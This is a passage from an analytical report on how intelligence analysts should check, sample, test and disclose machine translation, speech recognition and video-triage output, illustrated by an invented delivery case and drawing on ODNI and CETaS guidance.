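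These figures assume that the reviewer replaces what she rejects. If she only flags it for someone else to check, a wrong objection wastes time but does not create an error. An all-source analyst can therefore question a translation quite freely, as long as she does not rewrite it to fit what she expected.

Rejecting correct output can be as disastrous as accepting wrong output. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own judgement.

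Unaided judgement also has an error rate, which agencies may never have measured. The two Persian language analysts in the triage experiment initially agreed only moderately about which comments were relevant, and people who compared unfamiliar voices did worse than a forensic system. A machine that is wrong in 8 per cent of cases may look unacceptable to an agency that does not know its tired staff are wrong in 10 per cent at the end of a shift.

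### What studies of analysts have found

Interviews and small evaluations with analysts can reveal what general experiments miss. In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published a study of human-machine teaming in intelligence analysis, based on consultations with people in the field. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the study found real potential for machine learning in triage, but stressed that how analysts handle the output depends heavily on the work they do. It also found that technical explanations tended to concentrate on mathematics. Anna Knack, the lead author, told UKAuthority that a new challenge was to present the right amount of information about a model's performance, so that users keep "the appropriate level of trust".

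*A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022) found that analysts' trust in an AI system often depends partly on how other people, such as its developers or the users of its output, interact with it, and on whether analysts were involved in its development. An analyst may therefore accept a speaker label because a respected colleague used the system last month. The colleague's use is much less informative if she also trusted the system because someone else had used it than if she checked the system's labels.

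*Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) describes CISpaces, a prototype tool developed and evaluated with professional analysts. CISpaces helps an analyst to lay out evidence as a network of arguments and identify which hypotheses survive the objections to them. It also records where information came from and can combine reports gathered from the public. The tool supports the stage between collecting information and comparing finished hypotheses. Analysts normally do this work in their heads or with general office software, but a reviewer can examine their reasoning only if it is written down.

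The analysts' responses suggested that they would be willing to use CISpaces in their daily work. They mainly criticised its interface and its poor fit with the formats their organisations use. Toniolo and colleagues conclude that the methods may improve performance, but they used the Technology Acceptance Model, which mainly measures whether users find a tool useful and easy to use and whether they intend to adopt it. Good scores are encouraging for a prototype but do not show that analysts will reach more correct conclusions with CISpaces. In the translation experiments, people liked some aids that did not help them much. The developers also evaluated their own tool, with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, so an independent test would be valuable.

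The number of participants limits some conclusions much more than others. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021) drew on interviews with six experienced analysts. Six people, or perhaps just one, can identify a serious problem that designers had overlooked. But if all six had said they always checked a translation before using it, as many as 39 per cent of analysts might still not do so (the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent interval), even if the six were a random sample and answered truthfully.

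Another limit of interviews is that an analyst cannot describe an error she never noticed, and more interviews would not change that. She can explain why she trusts a tool, what she does when she doubts it and when she has no time to check. To find what she missed, someone has to compare her work with the original material.

### From cadets and physicians to analysts

Trained analysts may well be better reviewers than the public. Those in the Persian triage experiment were more confident when they were right, and intelligence training encourages people to look for evidence against their first idea. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of participant did not significantly affect how well people and AI worked together. Their comparison covered very different tasks and could have missed an advantage for analysts, but it gives no reason to assume one.

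The aircraft experiments differ from intelligence review in ways that could make their results too pessimistic or too optimistic. Participants had only seconds to answer, while a language analyst can replay a call. But in the easier rounds they could see everything they needed, whereas an all-source analyst cannot see the original meaning at all. The adviser was also wrong half the time, which should make people wary. If only 8 per cent of translations contain a serious error, an analyst may work for days without finding one, and a 12-minute survey cannot show how her attention changes over several months.

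The physicians who judged Chinese discharge instructions are a closer comparison in one respect, because they were experts relying on a language they could not read. Their success with back-translation doesn't apply to an all-source analyst, who lacks the original, but the danger of a reassuring quality label probably does.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that none of the aircraft rounds tested errors of omission. Participants always received advice before they could change an answer. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about how an analyst with an uneventful six-minute summary decides whether to open the rest of the video.

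An agency that wants to know what share of serious errors its reviewers catch has to measure it on its own material. To estimate a share of around 60 per cent to within ten percentage points, it would need about 92 serious errors. If 8 per cent of translations contained one, it would have to collect some 1,150 translations, and a second language analyst would have to check all of them carefully enough to find what the first one missed. Planting errors would be quicker, but if this made errors much more common than usual, the reviewers would probably become more alert and catch a larger share than they normally do.

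## Working practices that keep the conclusion with the analyst

The way an agency organises its analysts' work partly determines how many machine errors reach its assessments. Agencies publish little about their procedures, so much of the public evidence comes from the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences (LAS), a collaboration between the NSA and North Carolina State University. LAS researchers build prototypes with working analysts, often at an eight-week summer conference. Lawyers also provide useful evidence, because they too use software to sort far more documents than they can read.

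### Links to the exact second of the source

An analyst who has to search a recording for the words behind an English sentence will often skip the check. Software can make the check quicker by storing the start and end time of each word in the transcript and linking each translated sentence to those times. When the analyst quotes a sentence, the drafting software copies the link into her assessment, so a reviewer can click on the sentence and hear what the caller said. If the link also opens the transcript and shows the software version, the reviewer can find out where an error began.

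*A Visual Analytics Solution for Automated Speech Recognition Analysis and Exploration* (Ha, Lim and colleagues, 2024) describes ConFides, a prototype designed with LAS and US Defense Department analysts. Clicking on a segment of the transcript plays its audio, and each word's underline is fainter where the recogniser is less confident. The designers left out search-and-replace so that analysts would listen before making changes.

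Ha and colleagues demonstrated ConFides on President Nixon's secret White House recordings, using it to answer questions about two pandas that China had given the United States. The speech recogniser had transcribed "pandas" only twice in an hour and a half, once with 52 per cent confidence. Playing the audio showed that it had also transcribed the word as "pan" and "panther". But when "April 1st" appeared with 100 per cent confidence, the analyst in the demonstration accepted it as the pandas' arrival date without listening. Amazon, which supplied the recogniser, does not publish how it calculates confidence scores, and Ha and colleagues warn against treating them as absolute truth. A date that answers the analyst's main question is worth checking against the audio, whatever its score.

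In *SummShaper*, Harrison, Evans and colleagues tested links in written summaries at the 2024 LAS summer conference. Clicking a link scrolled the original document to the matching line. Five analysts read five summaries, three of which contained two invented sentences each. The analysts often noticed the inventions, but some were conspicuous, such as a claim that the conference would produce an AI able to predict geopolitical events with 90 per cent accuracy. No group worked without links, so the test cannot show how much the links helped.

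One analyst liked the links but found them a bit distracting, and another said that sentences with several sources took longer to check. Another comment mentioned citations that pointed to irrelevant text. Links show a reviewer where to look, but someone still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, reviewed journalists' use of transcription and translation tools and found that the most promising workflows make human review easy (CNTI, 2025).

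A claim that something did not happen should link to a record of which hours of footage the software searched, how often it sampled them and when something blocked the camera. This is because no single moment of footage can show, for example, that only one vehicle came to the building.

### Checks that rise with the consequence

A translation made for triage can end up as evidence in an assessment without anyone checking it again. An agency can prevent this by matching the required check to how the analyst will use the output.

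| Use of the machine output | Check required first |
|---|---|
| Deciding what to examine next | No check of each item, but regular random samples |
| Passing on a lead within the agency | The analyst opens the link and confirms that it leads to the right recording or clip |
| Supporting a conclusion in an assessment | A language analyst or other specialist examines the original passage |
| Supporting an arrest, an attack or another action that could cause serious harm | A second specialist examines the original independently, and an analyst looks for evidence from a separate source |

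Checking takes time, so the same rule should not apply to everything. Suppose 8 per cent of translations contain a serious error, a language analyst catches 60 per cent of those errors, and each check takes half an hour. She will catch about one serious error for every ten hours of work. Ten hours is little time to spend to avoid arresting the wrong person, but a lot to spend to avoid opening an irrelevant call.

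The scale works only if the drafting software records each check and prevents analysts from using unchecked passages to support a conclusion. In an emergency, a senior officer could send a warning before the check, provided that the recipient knows it is unchecked and the check is done afterwards. No published trial has compared agencies that use such a scale with agencies that do not. The argument for it is based on the arithmetic and on evidence that people who cannot read the original often miss errors.

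### Letting the system give no answer

When a word is unclear, a speech recogniser usually outputs a plausible one. An agency can instead set it to leave a marked gap when its confidence falls below a threshold, and to send the passage to a person. The analyst might then read "The delivery goes to [unclear] on Thursday", with a link to that second of audio. A speaker identification system could similarly give no result when a recording contains too little speech.

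In the earlier example, the software marked 200 of the 1,000 translations as doubtful, and these included 50 of the 80 with serious errors. If the software withholds those 200, the rate of serious errors in the translations it releases is just under 4 per cent instead of 8. But it also withholds 150 translations with no serious error, and a language analyst would need about 100 hours to check all 200 calls.

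If nobody has those 100 hours, abstention could do harm. Software confidence tends to be lowest for dialect speech and poor recordings, so an agency that left unclear calls until last would neglect the people whose speech its software handles worst. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for handling emergency calls from people with Caribbean accents, instead moves low-confidence calls up the queue, especially if the caller also sounds distressed.

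Intelligence agencies could usefully copy the idea of giving unclear calls priority. Distress would be a poorer guide to priority for them, because people planning something in private may sound calm. Even for emergencies, *TRIDENT* analyses the words separately from the voice, since a trained responder may report a life-threatening fire without sounding alarmed.

### Time and authority to reject an output

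If checking a call properly takes half an hour, a language analyst can check 16 calls in an eight-hour shift. If she is assigned 40, her managers have in effect accepted the other 24 unchecked, even if she signs for all 40. They should either give her more time or reduce the number of calls that need a check.

She also needs the authority to reject a translation without supplying the right one. Her rejection should block any claim that depends on the passage until someone resolves it, and a manager who overrules her should have to record why. For the most important passages, she should write down what she hears before she sees the transcript, although existing experiments do not show how much this helps.

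Career incentives can undermine the analyst's authority over the conclusion. In *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community*, Block, Bookner and colleagues (2023) learned from earlier research and conversations with analysts that promotion depends partly on how often people issue reports and how much work carries their name. An analyst who stops a report because of a doubtful translation may therefore harm her own prospects and a colleague's. Managers could count well-founded rejections as completed work.

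Managers can use the rate at which reviewers reject machine translations to see whether they are checking them at all. If 8 per cent of translations contain serious errors and reviewers catch 60 per cent of them, reviewers should reject about 48 translations in every 1,000. A team that rejects only two in 1,000 is probably approving translations without checking them. But managers should not set a target for rejections, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good translations.

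### Sampling what the software set aside

An agency can find out what triage misses by having language analysts listen to a random sample of discarded calls. It should mix in some calls that the software selected, without telling the analysts which they are, because analysts who know that every call was discarded may expect to find nothing.

Suppose they find no relevant calls in a sample of 300. If p is the share of all discarded calls that are relevant, the chance of this result is:

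P(no relevant calls in 300) = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so 1 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound. If the software discarded 100,000 calls, about 1,000 of them could still be relevant. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. For samples of more than 30, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

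To reduce the bound to 100 calls, the agency would need to find nothing relevant in a sample of 3,000. At five minutes a call, that would take 250 hours instead of 25. The true number of missed calls may be far below the bound, or even zero. But if triage had found 900 relevant calls, the agency could not use the smaller sample to rule out that triage had missed more than half of all relevant calls.

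The bound is also much looser for small groups. If 5 per cent of the discarded calls are in the caller's dialect, a sample of 300 will contain only about 15 of them. If none of those 15 is relevant, the upper bound for that dialect is about 18 per cent, or 900 of its 5,000 discarded calls. An agency that worries about a particular dialect should therefore sample it separately.

When a sample from the discard pile contains relevant items, analysts can use it to estimate a range for how many the whole pile holds. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, written for lawyers who sort documents with software, gives an example in which three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 imply between 60 and 810 in the discard pile.

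The American law firm Sidley describes a dispute in which a sample of almost 2,400 discarded documents contained two relevant ones, implying about 530 among all 660,000 discarded. A later targeted search found 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. A court-appointed official thought this cast doubt on the sampling, but a random sample of that size had only about a one in ten chance of including any of the 28, so their absence is weak evidence against the sampling. It is better to use both methods, because the sample estimates how many relevant documents remain and the search finds some of them.

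Sampling only the documents that the software discarded can also hide mistakes by human reviewers. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. A sample of the discarded documents contained nothing relevant, so the software reported that the review had found 100 per cent of the relevant documents. An expert then examined a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the review had classified each document, and the estimate fell to 64 per cent. Reviewers had wrongly dismissed relevant documents that the software had shown them.

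*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared the two ways of sampling in a real review of 169,000 documents. In the five results that Forrest lists, sampling only the discards overstated the share found by 16 to 36 percentage points. Forrest works for a document-review company and advises plaintiffs, who benefit when courts demand more thorough searches, so he may have chosen striking examples. The size of the problem may also differ for telephone calls. Even so, an agency should sample the calls its reviewers dismissed and those they kept, as well as those the software discarded.

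### Tests on the agency's own languages, channels and footage

Suppliers' test results are a poor guide to performance on an agency's own recordings. Before adopting a speech recogniser, an agency should collect calls from the dialects and telephone lines it deals with and have language analysts transcribe them under agreed spelling rules. It should withhold these calls from the supplier so that the supplier cannot tune the software to them. The agency can then set a pass mark for each dialect and each use, counting errors that change the meaning separately from minor ones. To test video software, it can use its own cameras to film people delivering boxes or handing over packages at unfamiliar sites.

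The NSA has long tested speech tools before operational use, and one of its newsletter articles announced an audio laboratory for this purpose. NSA's *How Is Human Language Technology Progressing?* reports that noisy radio recordings seriously degraded performance in a deployment with new Pashto and Farsi speech recognisers, but analysts could still find the speakers they were looking for. A set of tools can therefore fail at transcription and still be useful for searching the same recordings.

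Tests should include the analysts who will use the software. NSA's *Volunteers Wanted* (2005) invited at least 20 voice language analysts to spend two hours making decisions from machine transcripts. It excluded anyone who had taken part in the previous study because the researchers were reusing that study's recordings. A participant who remembered a call would have made the transcripts look more useful than they were.

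An agency has to repeat the tests after every model update, because a model that is better overall may be worse for some speakers. Suppose an update corrects 50 of 80 serious errors but introduces 20 new ones, 15 of them in one dialect. The total falls to 50, yet analysts who work on that dialect may be worse off. The agency must also reset its confidence thresholds, since a score of 0.8 may not mean the same in the new version. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the agency needs a contract that lets it keep the tested version until it has tested the next one.

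Recent work at LAS shows why the tests should reproduce the way analysts use the software. NC State's *AI Research for National Security* reports that a team at the 2026 summer conference recorded itself reading scripts in noisy places, including a restaurant and a moving car. The team used several models together and gave their transcripts, along with background information about the conversation, to another model to reconcile. This raised the success rate from 68 to 80 per cent.

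The gain is encouraging, though people reading scripts probably speak more clearly than people on a private call. Background information could also lead a model to write a name that nobody said, as may have happened with the known man's family name. An agency could test for this by supplying a wrong name and counting how often it appears in the transcript. The agency should also keep a transcript made without the background information, so analysts can compare the two.

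### Using corrections without teaching the system its mistakes

Corrections from language analysts can improve a recogniser, but only if the agency knows which lines each analyst checked. An analyst may leave a line unchanged because she listened to it and found it right, or because she never played it. An agency that treats every unchanged line as correct will train the recogniser on some of its own errors. Redgrave described a similar problem in document review, where the software retrained on reviewers' wrong decisions as if they were correct.

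The agency should train the model only on passages that someone has compared with the original, and keep its test recordings out of the training material. The training material should also include some randomly chosen calls, because otherwise the model will learn mostly from the kinds of call it already selects.

Storing corrections beside the original output, instead of overwriting it, lets a later reviewer undo a mistaken correction and lets an auditor see what an analyst had in front of her when she wrote her assessment. Another team at the 2026 conference, working with emails from the failed company Enron, built a tool that maps relationships between people and, according to NC State, keeps analysts' corrections in a separate layer that others can review.

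Corrections must also reach anyone who has already used the faulty output. Analysts told Block and colleagues that reports sometimes "die" in a database because interested people are not notified or miss the notification, and that colleagues often rely on telephone calls instead. These preliminary findings suggest that an agency should not assume people will notice a corrected database entry. If assessments link to their sources, the software can notify everyone who cited the corrected passage.

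### The case for keeping language analysts

Source checks, sampling, acceptance tests and corrections all need people who understand the language. In June 2026, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* argued that Britain and the United States should address their shortage of military linguists by training more, not by investing in AI. In 2016, fewer than 500 people in Britain's armed forces had professional working proficiency in a foreign language. By 2023, only three of the US Army's eight active-duty special operations formations met their language target.

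The article's best evidence comes from Israel, whose military has used translation software heavily. In 2025 the head of its Intelligence Corps language school said the war in Gaza had shown that technology could not replace people in language work, and that the army would recruit more people to do it. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the planned recruitment is a real change of policy. The article is less convincing about what current software can do. Some of its examples concern machine translation in the Bosnian War and a handheld translator in Iraq, and others involve gestures and manners that matter more in a face-to-face meeting than in a recorded call.

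Agencies may never have enough language analysts. NSA's *Finding Nuggets* (2015), a leaked staff newsletter, described the underlying problem as a lack of talented language analysts "to process everything we collect". The shortage is a strong argument for machine triage, but it is also a reason to protect the skills of the few analysts an agency has.

NC State's *How can A.I. Transform Voice Language Analysis?* (2024) notes that speech recognition and similar tools have added tasks to language analysts' work. It describes interface designs that students made with LAS for three roles: a scanner who finds relevant material, a translator, and a quality controller who reviews translations and the reports that cite them.

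Evidence on loss of skill is limited. A US Army Arabic linguist quoted by the Foreign Policy Research Institute said that many linguists fail their annual recertification tests. He also recalled that his team in Iraq was half Arabic and half Korean linguists, who ended up doing other jobs. His account suggests that language skills fade without practice, but it comes from one veteran and does not concern machine translation.

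An agency could study how correcting machine transcripts affects language analysts' listening skills by assigning some analysts to correct transcripts and others to work directly from audio, then testing both groups each year. In the meantime, it could have all of them transcribe a few calls without software, which would keep them in practice and provide transcripts for its acceptance tests.

### The invented case under these practices

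In the invented case, the checks might take five people about four hours of work in total and lead to a more modest assessment than the analyst had hoped to write.

1. A scanner sees that software has flagged the call and proposed the known man as the caller. She opens the link and confirms that the recording contains two men speaking the dialect. She may write "possible match, unchecked" in a request for further work, but nothing yet goes into an assessment.

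2. A language analyst who knows the dialect listens before she reads the transcript. She hears that a delivery will go to the workshop on Thursday, with no "not" in the sentence. She cannot make out a name in the greeting, although the transcript contains the known man's family name. The processing record shows that the recogniser had received the proposed speaker's name, so she rejects that word. The all-source analyst may now write that one man told another about a delivery to "the workshop", but she may not name either of them.

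3. A speech specialist confirms which man spoke the line and compares his voice with recordings of the known man and of other men who speak the dialect. The likelihood ratio is 50, not the 1,000 that the system first reported. Starting from ten relevant recordings in 100,000, this gives a probability of only about 0.5 per cent that the caller is the known man. The analyst may keep him as a lead for further collection, but may not write that he was the caller.

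4. Before she opens the video summary, the all-source analyst writes down what would count for and against a delivery. She then plays the original footage around each clip and confirms that two people carried boxes from a van into the building. She may report what she saw and when. She had also wanted to write that no other vehicle came, but someone would need four hours to watch the whole recording at three times normal speed. Her conclusion does not depend on that claim, so she leaves it out.

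5. She asks how the agency chose this building and learns that it had cameras on five possible workshops. A van at one of them is therefore weak evidence that this is the right building. She may write that the footage is consistent with the call, but not that it confirms the call.

6. Because police may search the building on the strength of the assessment, a second language analyst listens to the call without seeing her colleague's notes. She agrees with the translation, then checks every sentence of the draft against its link. One sentence describes two people carrying "the delivery" into the building, and she rejects it because nothing in the footage shows that these boxes were the delivery the caller meant. The all-source analyst changes "the delivery" to "boxes".

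## How machine contributions are reported to decision-makers

Every claim left in the invented case's assessment has now been checked, but a minister or police commander cannot tell that from the claims themselves. "A man said that a delivery would go to the workshop" reads the same whether two language analysts listened to the call or software translated it and nobody listened. The analyst has to tell readers which happened, without obscuring the conclusion with software details that few of them could interpret.

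The most serious public example of reports not disclosing AI's role comes from Israel. In *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, an investigation for The Washington Post, Dwoskin (2024) reported former officials' claim that intelligence reports to senior leaders did not show whether findings came from analysts or AI. The investigation also reported that an internal audit had found weaknesses in the military's Arabic-language systems. A commander who knew about the audit would have wanted to give less weight to findings from those systems, but could not have done so selectively if the reports did not identify which findings those were.

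According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, an intelligence analyst vetted the software's recommendations before a senior officer added targets to the "target bank". But a leader cannot tell from this vetting alone which findings began as machine output, or how long the analyst spent on each. Time may have been short, since Ynetnews cites two people familiar with the intelligence work as saying that AI allowed the military to keep up a relentless pace of air strikes.

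The Israeli military told the Associated Press that its officers examine targets independently, but this does not address what senior leaders could see in their reports. The former officials may have had their own disagreements with the commanders who introduced the software, and their general claim does not establish that every report failed to show which findings came from software. The military could settle the matter by giving a sample of the reports to someone who had not worked on them and asking that person to identify those findings.

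### What the analytic standards require

American analysts already have to explain where their conclusions come from. ODNI's analytic standards include nine rules of tradecraft, and the table applies the four most relevant ones to the invented case.

| ODNI requirement | What it means for the invented case |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | Say whether anyone who knows the dialect heard the call, and how clear the recording was |
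| Explain the likelihood of a judgement, the analyst's confidence in its basis and the causes of uncertainty | Say how likely it is that this building is "the workshop", and which missing information makes that uncertain |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Report the words on the recording as information, and the link to this building as a judgement |
| Assess plausible alternatives | Consider another caller, another building or an ordinary delivery |

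ODNI also asks analysts to explain what would follow if an important assumption proved wrong, and what new information would change their judgement. It provides seven likelihood bands, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) through "roughly even chance" (45 to 55) to "almost certain" (95 to 99). The British equivalents are the Probability Yardstick for likelihood and the Analytical Confidence Rating for confidence.

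A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets the rules for citing sources. Under both directives, analysts describe what affects the quality of each source. ODNI also strongly encourages them to summarise briefly the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole and to identify which sources matter most to the main judgements. Analysts can use this summary to note that a conclusion depends on an unchecked translation.

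ODNI's amendments to the analytic standards since 2015 require annual training and strengthen the independence of the ombuds, an official analysts can go to with concerns about bias or poor tradecraft. The standards still do not mention AI. An archived list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, carries a notice that the community's policies are under review for compliance with executive direction, so the standards' wording may change again.

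### Error rates, reliability and confidence

An analyst cannot translate a machine's error rate directly into the probability terms these standards require. In the earlier archive search, the speaker identification software wrongly accepted only 1 per cent of other people's recordings, yet fewer than one in 100 of its flags were correct. Its supplier could truthfully say that it is 99 per cent accurate at rejecting the wrong people. A reader might take this to mean that a match is "almost certain" to be right, when the nearest term on ODNI's scale is "almost no chance".

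An error rate is an average over many recordings, whereas a likelihood term in an assessment describes a single claim. An agency might find serious errors in 8 per cent of its translations overall but in 30 per cent of those from one dialect, and a language analyst who has listened to a particular line in that dialect may still be nearly certain that its translation is right. The analyst writing the assessment should therefore not give either rate as the probability of her conclusion.

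An error rate is also a poor substitute for a source's reliability. ODNI's list of factors that affect source quality includes access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, which suit a human informant, but software has no motives. An informant who has reported accurately on a smuggling ring for years will probably know as much next month, whereas a new version or a worse telephone line can suddenly change software's accuracy. CETaS's 2024 study of AI and strategic decision-making cites research in which 91 per cent of machine learning models got worse over time as new data diverged from their training data.

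The caller is also a source. He may be lying, joking or repeating a rumour, even if the translation is accurate. If an assessment says only that its source is "reliable", a reader cannot tell whether the analyst means the caller or the software that processed his words, so she should describe the two separately.

Analytical confidence depends on the whole basis for a judgement, so accurate software does not justify high confidence on its own. The analyst could have a perfect transcript but low confidence because her only evidence is one remark in one call. If two well-placed informants and a delivery record independently supported the same conclusion, she could have high confidence despite a poor transcript.

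CETaS proposed a way to bring technical measures into the existing language. Analysts would receive several measures, such as error rates and details of the training data, and reduce them to the model's accuracy and its past consistency. From these two they would produce a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would help them choose a likelihood term and write a confidence statement.

The proposal would spare a minister from interpreting technical measures she has no time to learn. But a single rating could hide how rare the target is. The speaker identification software in the example might receive a high rating for being accurate and consistent in tests, even though nearly all its flags in the archive would be wrong. The rating would be useful only if analysts worked it out for the particular search or dialect.

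### American rules for citing and marking AI

ODNI has begun to issue more specific rules. On 2 December 2024 it issued a standard for citing open-source and commercial information that also covers AI-generated reporting, classification models and generative AI, according to Federal News Network. The standard replaced a 2017 version and is unclassified, so companies and universities can use it too.

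According to a guide by Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool as a source. An analyst must cite the tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed. For software that identifies objects in satellite images, the citation could include the software's training data, its accuracy and the confidence threshold the analyst used. For generative AI, it could include the model version and the prompt, since a different prompt can produce a different summary. When a company sells data that someone else created, the citation should identify the original owner and any changes made since.

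These requirements would help with many machine outputs, but the standard concerns publicly and commercially available information. It would apply to software that translated a foreign television broadcast, for example, but not to the same software translating an intercepted private call, even if it made the same mistakes.

A broader rule followed in January 2025. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires agencies to tell recipients, "such as through a watermark", when AI has produced or substantially influenced the intelligence data they receive. The rule covers more than finished assessments, so it should benefit all-source analysts as well as ministers. A machine translation should already be marked when it reaches an analyst, so that she does not mistake it for a language analyst's work.

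The directive also requires agencies to keep AI output traceable to its inputs as far as practicable, and to let staff challenge and reject the software's recommendations. Staff remain accountable for the analysis. These provisions would support useful labelling of machine contributions, because analysts can describe a contribution only if they can find out what it was.

The marking rule has two weaknesses. It allows agencies to omit the mark for operational reasons, for security, or to protect sources and methods, so a reader who sees no mark cannot tell whether people did all the work or an exception applied. Most of the directive also does not apply to free, unmodified AI that agencies use lawfully and on the same terms as the public. A translation from a free public website could therefore arrive unmarked, although the agency may know less about that tool's errors than about those of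 its own tools.

The directive covers the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), among other agencies. An "AI" watermark on one of the NGA's satellite images could mean either that software found a vehicle and an imagery analyst then confirmed it, or that software found the vehicle and nobody checked. The reader needs to know which of these happened far more than she needs to know that AI was involved.

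*Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) provides a more informative example, though it is a personal paper by a former director for analysis at the NGA rather than an agency product. In a two-sentence disclaimer, Pierson states that AI tools gave limited editorial assistance and that all the substantive analysis and conclusions are the author's.

### What British officials wanted to know

The CETaS study is the most direct public evidence of how senior readers respond to such information. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned the study, which ran from June 2023 to January 2024. The researchers reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 participants, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed an invented threat to an election, using assessments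 supposedly based on the output of a machine learning classifier.

The officials examined the AI-derived findings much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources to corroborate the output. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to explain its cause. They thought the output could justify an investigation, but would not have taken high-stakes action on it alone.

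A minority of officials also asked how the model had been trained, how it had performed in earlier use and what technical evaluations had found. This minority led the discussion and, in doing so, excluded less technical colleagues from parts of it. One participant, who knew little about AI, said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". More technical detail in the main text would probably have made this worse. The officials found it essential to have an expert in the room to answer questions.

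CETaS made six recommendations:

1. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) should provide standard terms for AI's limitations, and guidance on when an assessment should mention AI at all.
2. Assessments should stay readable for people without technical knowledge, with further detail available on request, perhaps in an annex.
3. The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy should find out what training analysts need, and help to develop it.
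4. Decision-makers and their staff should be offered training in the basics of AI and how agencies test it.
5. Before high-stakes decisions that depend on AI-derived intelligence, experts should offer short, optional briefings on its limitations.
6. The government should create a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in analysis, while each organisation tests whether a system suits a particular problem.

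The second recommendation is the easiest to adopt and probably the most useful, since it gives a minister and her scientific adviser different amounts of detail about the same evidence. Accreditation would take more work. According to CETaS, the UK government had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems in 2024, and even with a certified speech recogniser, an analyst would still not know from the certificate how well it handled a particular dialect on a particular line.

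ODNI's rules of December 2024 and January 2025 address some of the same subjects as the CETaS study, particularly citation, marking and traceability. The British government's 2025 guidance on explaining uncertainty still uses the probability and analytical confidence scales, which CETaS wanted analysts to supplement. An accreditation programme or standard terms for AI would be better evidence that Britain had acted on the study than another general commitment to responsible AI.

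The exercise does not show how the officials would have reacted to the same intelligence without any mention of AI, because no comparison group received that version. The officials also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more cautious. The events and the AI system were fictional. Their requests are still good evidence of what senior readers think they need, but the exercise was not designed to test whether that information would improve their decisions.

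### When a label informs its reader

If every assessment carries an AI label, the label cannot help readers decide which ones need a closer look. Suppose an agency produces 100 assessments, 90 of which use machine output somewhere. In ten of those, the main conclusion depends on a translation that nobody has checked. A general AI label would appear on all 90, but only one in nine of them would have this problem, so readers who took the label as a warning would probably soon ignore it. A statement that the main conclusion depends on an unchecked translation would appear only on the ten assessments where that is true.

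Many participants in the CETaS study nevertheless thought that most final products needed only a statement that AI had been used, because the analyst is responsible for accounting for its limitations. The tabletop exercise suggests that such a statement alone would give officials a reason to worry about the evidence without showing whether the worry was justified. CETaS itself concluded that agencies need not label every use, and warned that details about a tool could lead readers to give it too much weight and neglect other sources.

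Experiments outside intelligence support this caution about labels. Reassuring quality labels led many physicians to accept a dangerous mistranslation, and West Point cadets deferred more often to an adviser described as extensively tested, although it was no more accurate than the other adviser. Labels can make readers trust machine output too much, and the tabletop exercise suggests that the word "AI" may also make them undervalue good output.

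An agency could measure both effects by giving officials old cases with known outcomes. Some officials would receive assessments with no label, some with a general AI label and some with a sentence describing what the software did and who checked it. The best version would lead officials to rely less on wrong findings while still relying on correct ones.

Until someone runs such a test, a reasonable rule is to mention the machine in the main text if an error in its output would change the judgement. If software only sorted the files or corrected the spelling, a note in the processing record is enough. Agencies should keep that record for every output, even those that need no visible label. If an audit later finds that a speech recogniser mishandles one dialect, the agency can search for every assessment that relied on the recogniser. The record would also make it practical to separate human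 and AI contributions, as Pfaff recommends.

### Rewriting one sentence

In the invented case, an analyst who wanted a short, confident conclusion might have written this before anyone checked the machine outputs:

> We assess with high confidence that the known man arranged Thursday's delivery to the workshop, which surveillance footage confirms.

After the checks, she could write:

> An unidentified man said in a call that a delivery would go to "the workshop" on Thursday. Two language analysts checked this against the recording. Clips from that day, which software selected from twelve hours of footage, show two people carrying boxes from a van into one of five buildings that might be the workshop.

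The table explains each change.

| First version | Second version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "We assess with high confidence" | Removed | The new sentence reports information, so the judgement and the confidence in it belong elsewhere |
| "the known man" | "An unidentified man" | The specialist's likelihood ratio of 50 leaves a probability of only about 0.5 per cent that the known man was calling |
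| "arranged" | "said … that a delivery would go" | The caller knew about a delivery, but someone else may have arranged it |
| No mention of a translation | "which two language analysts checked against the recording" | The reader learns that people who understand the dialect heard the words |
| "surveillance footage" | "clips that software selected from twelve hours of footage" | The reader will not assume that someone watched the whole day |
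| "delivery" and "confirms" | "boxes" and "show" | The footage fits the call, but nothing in it identifies the boxes as the delivery |
| "the workshop" | "one of five buildings that might be the workshop" | The agency was watching several places, so a van at one of them is weaker evidence |

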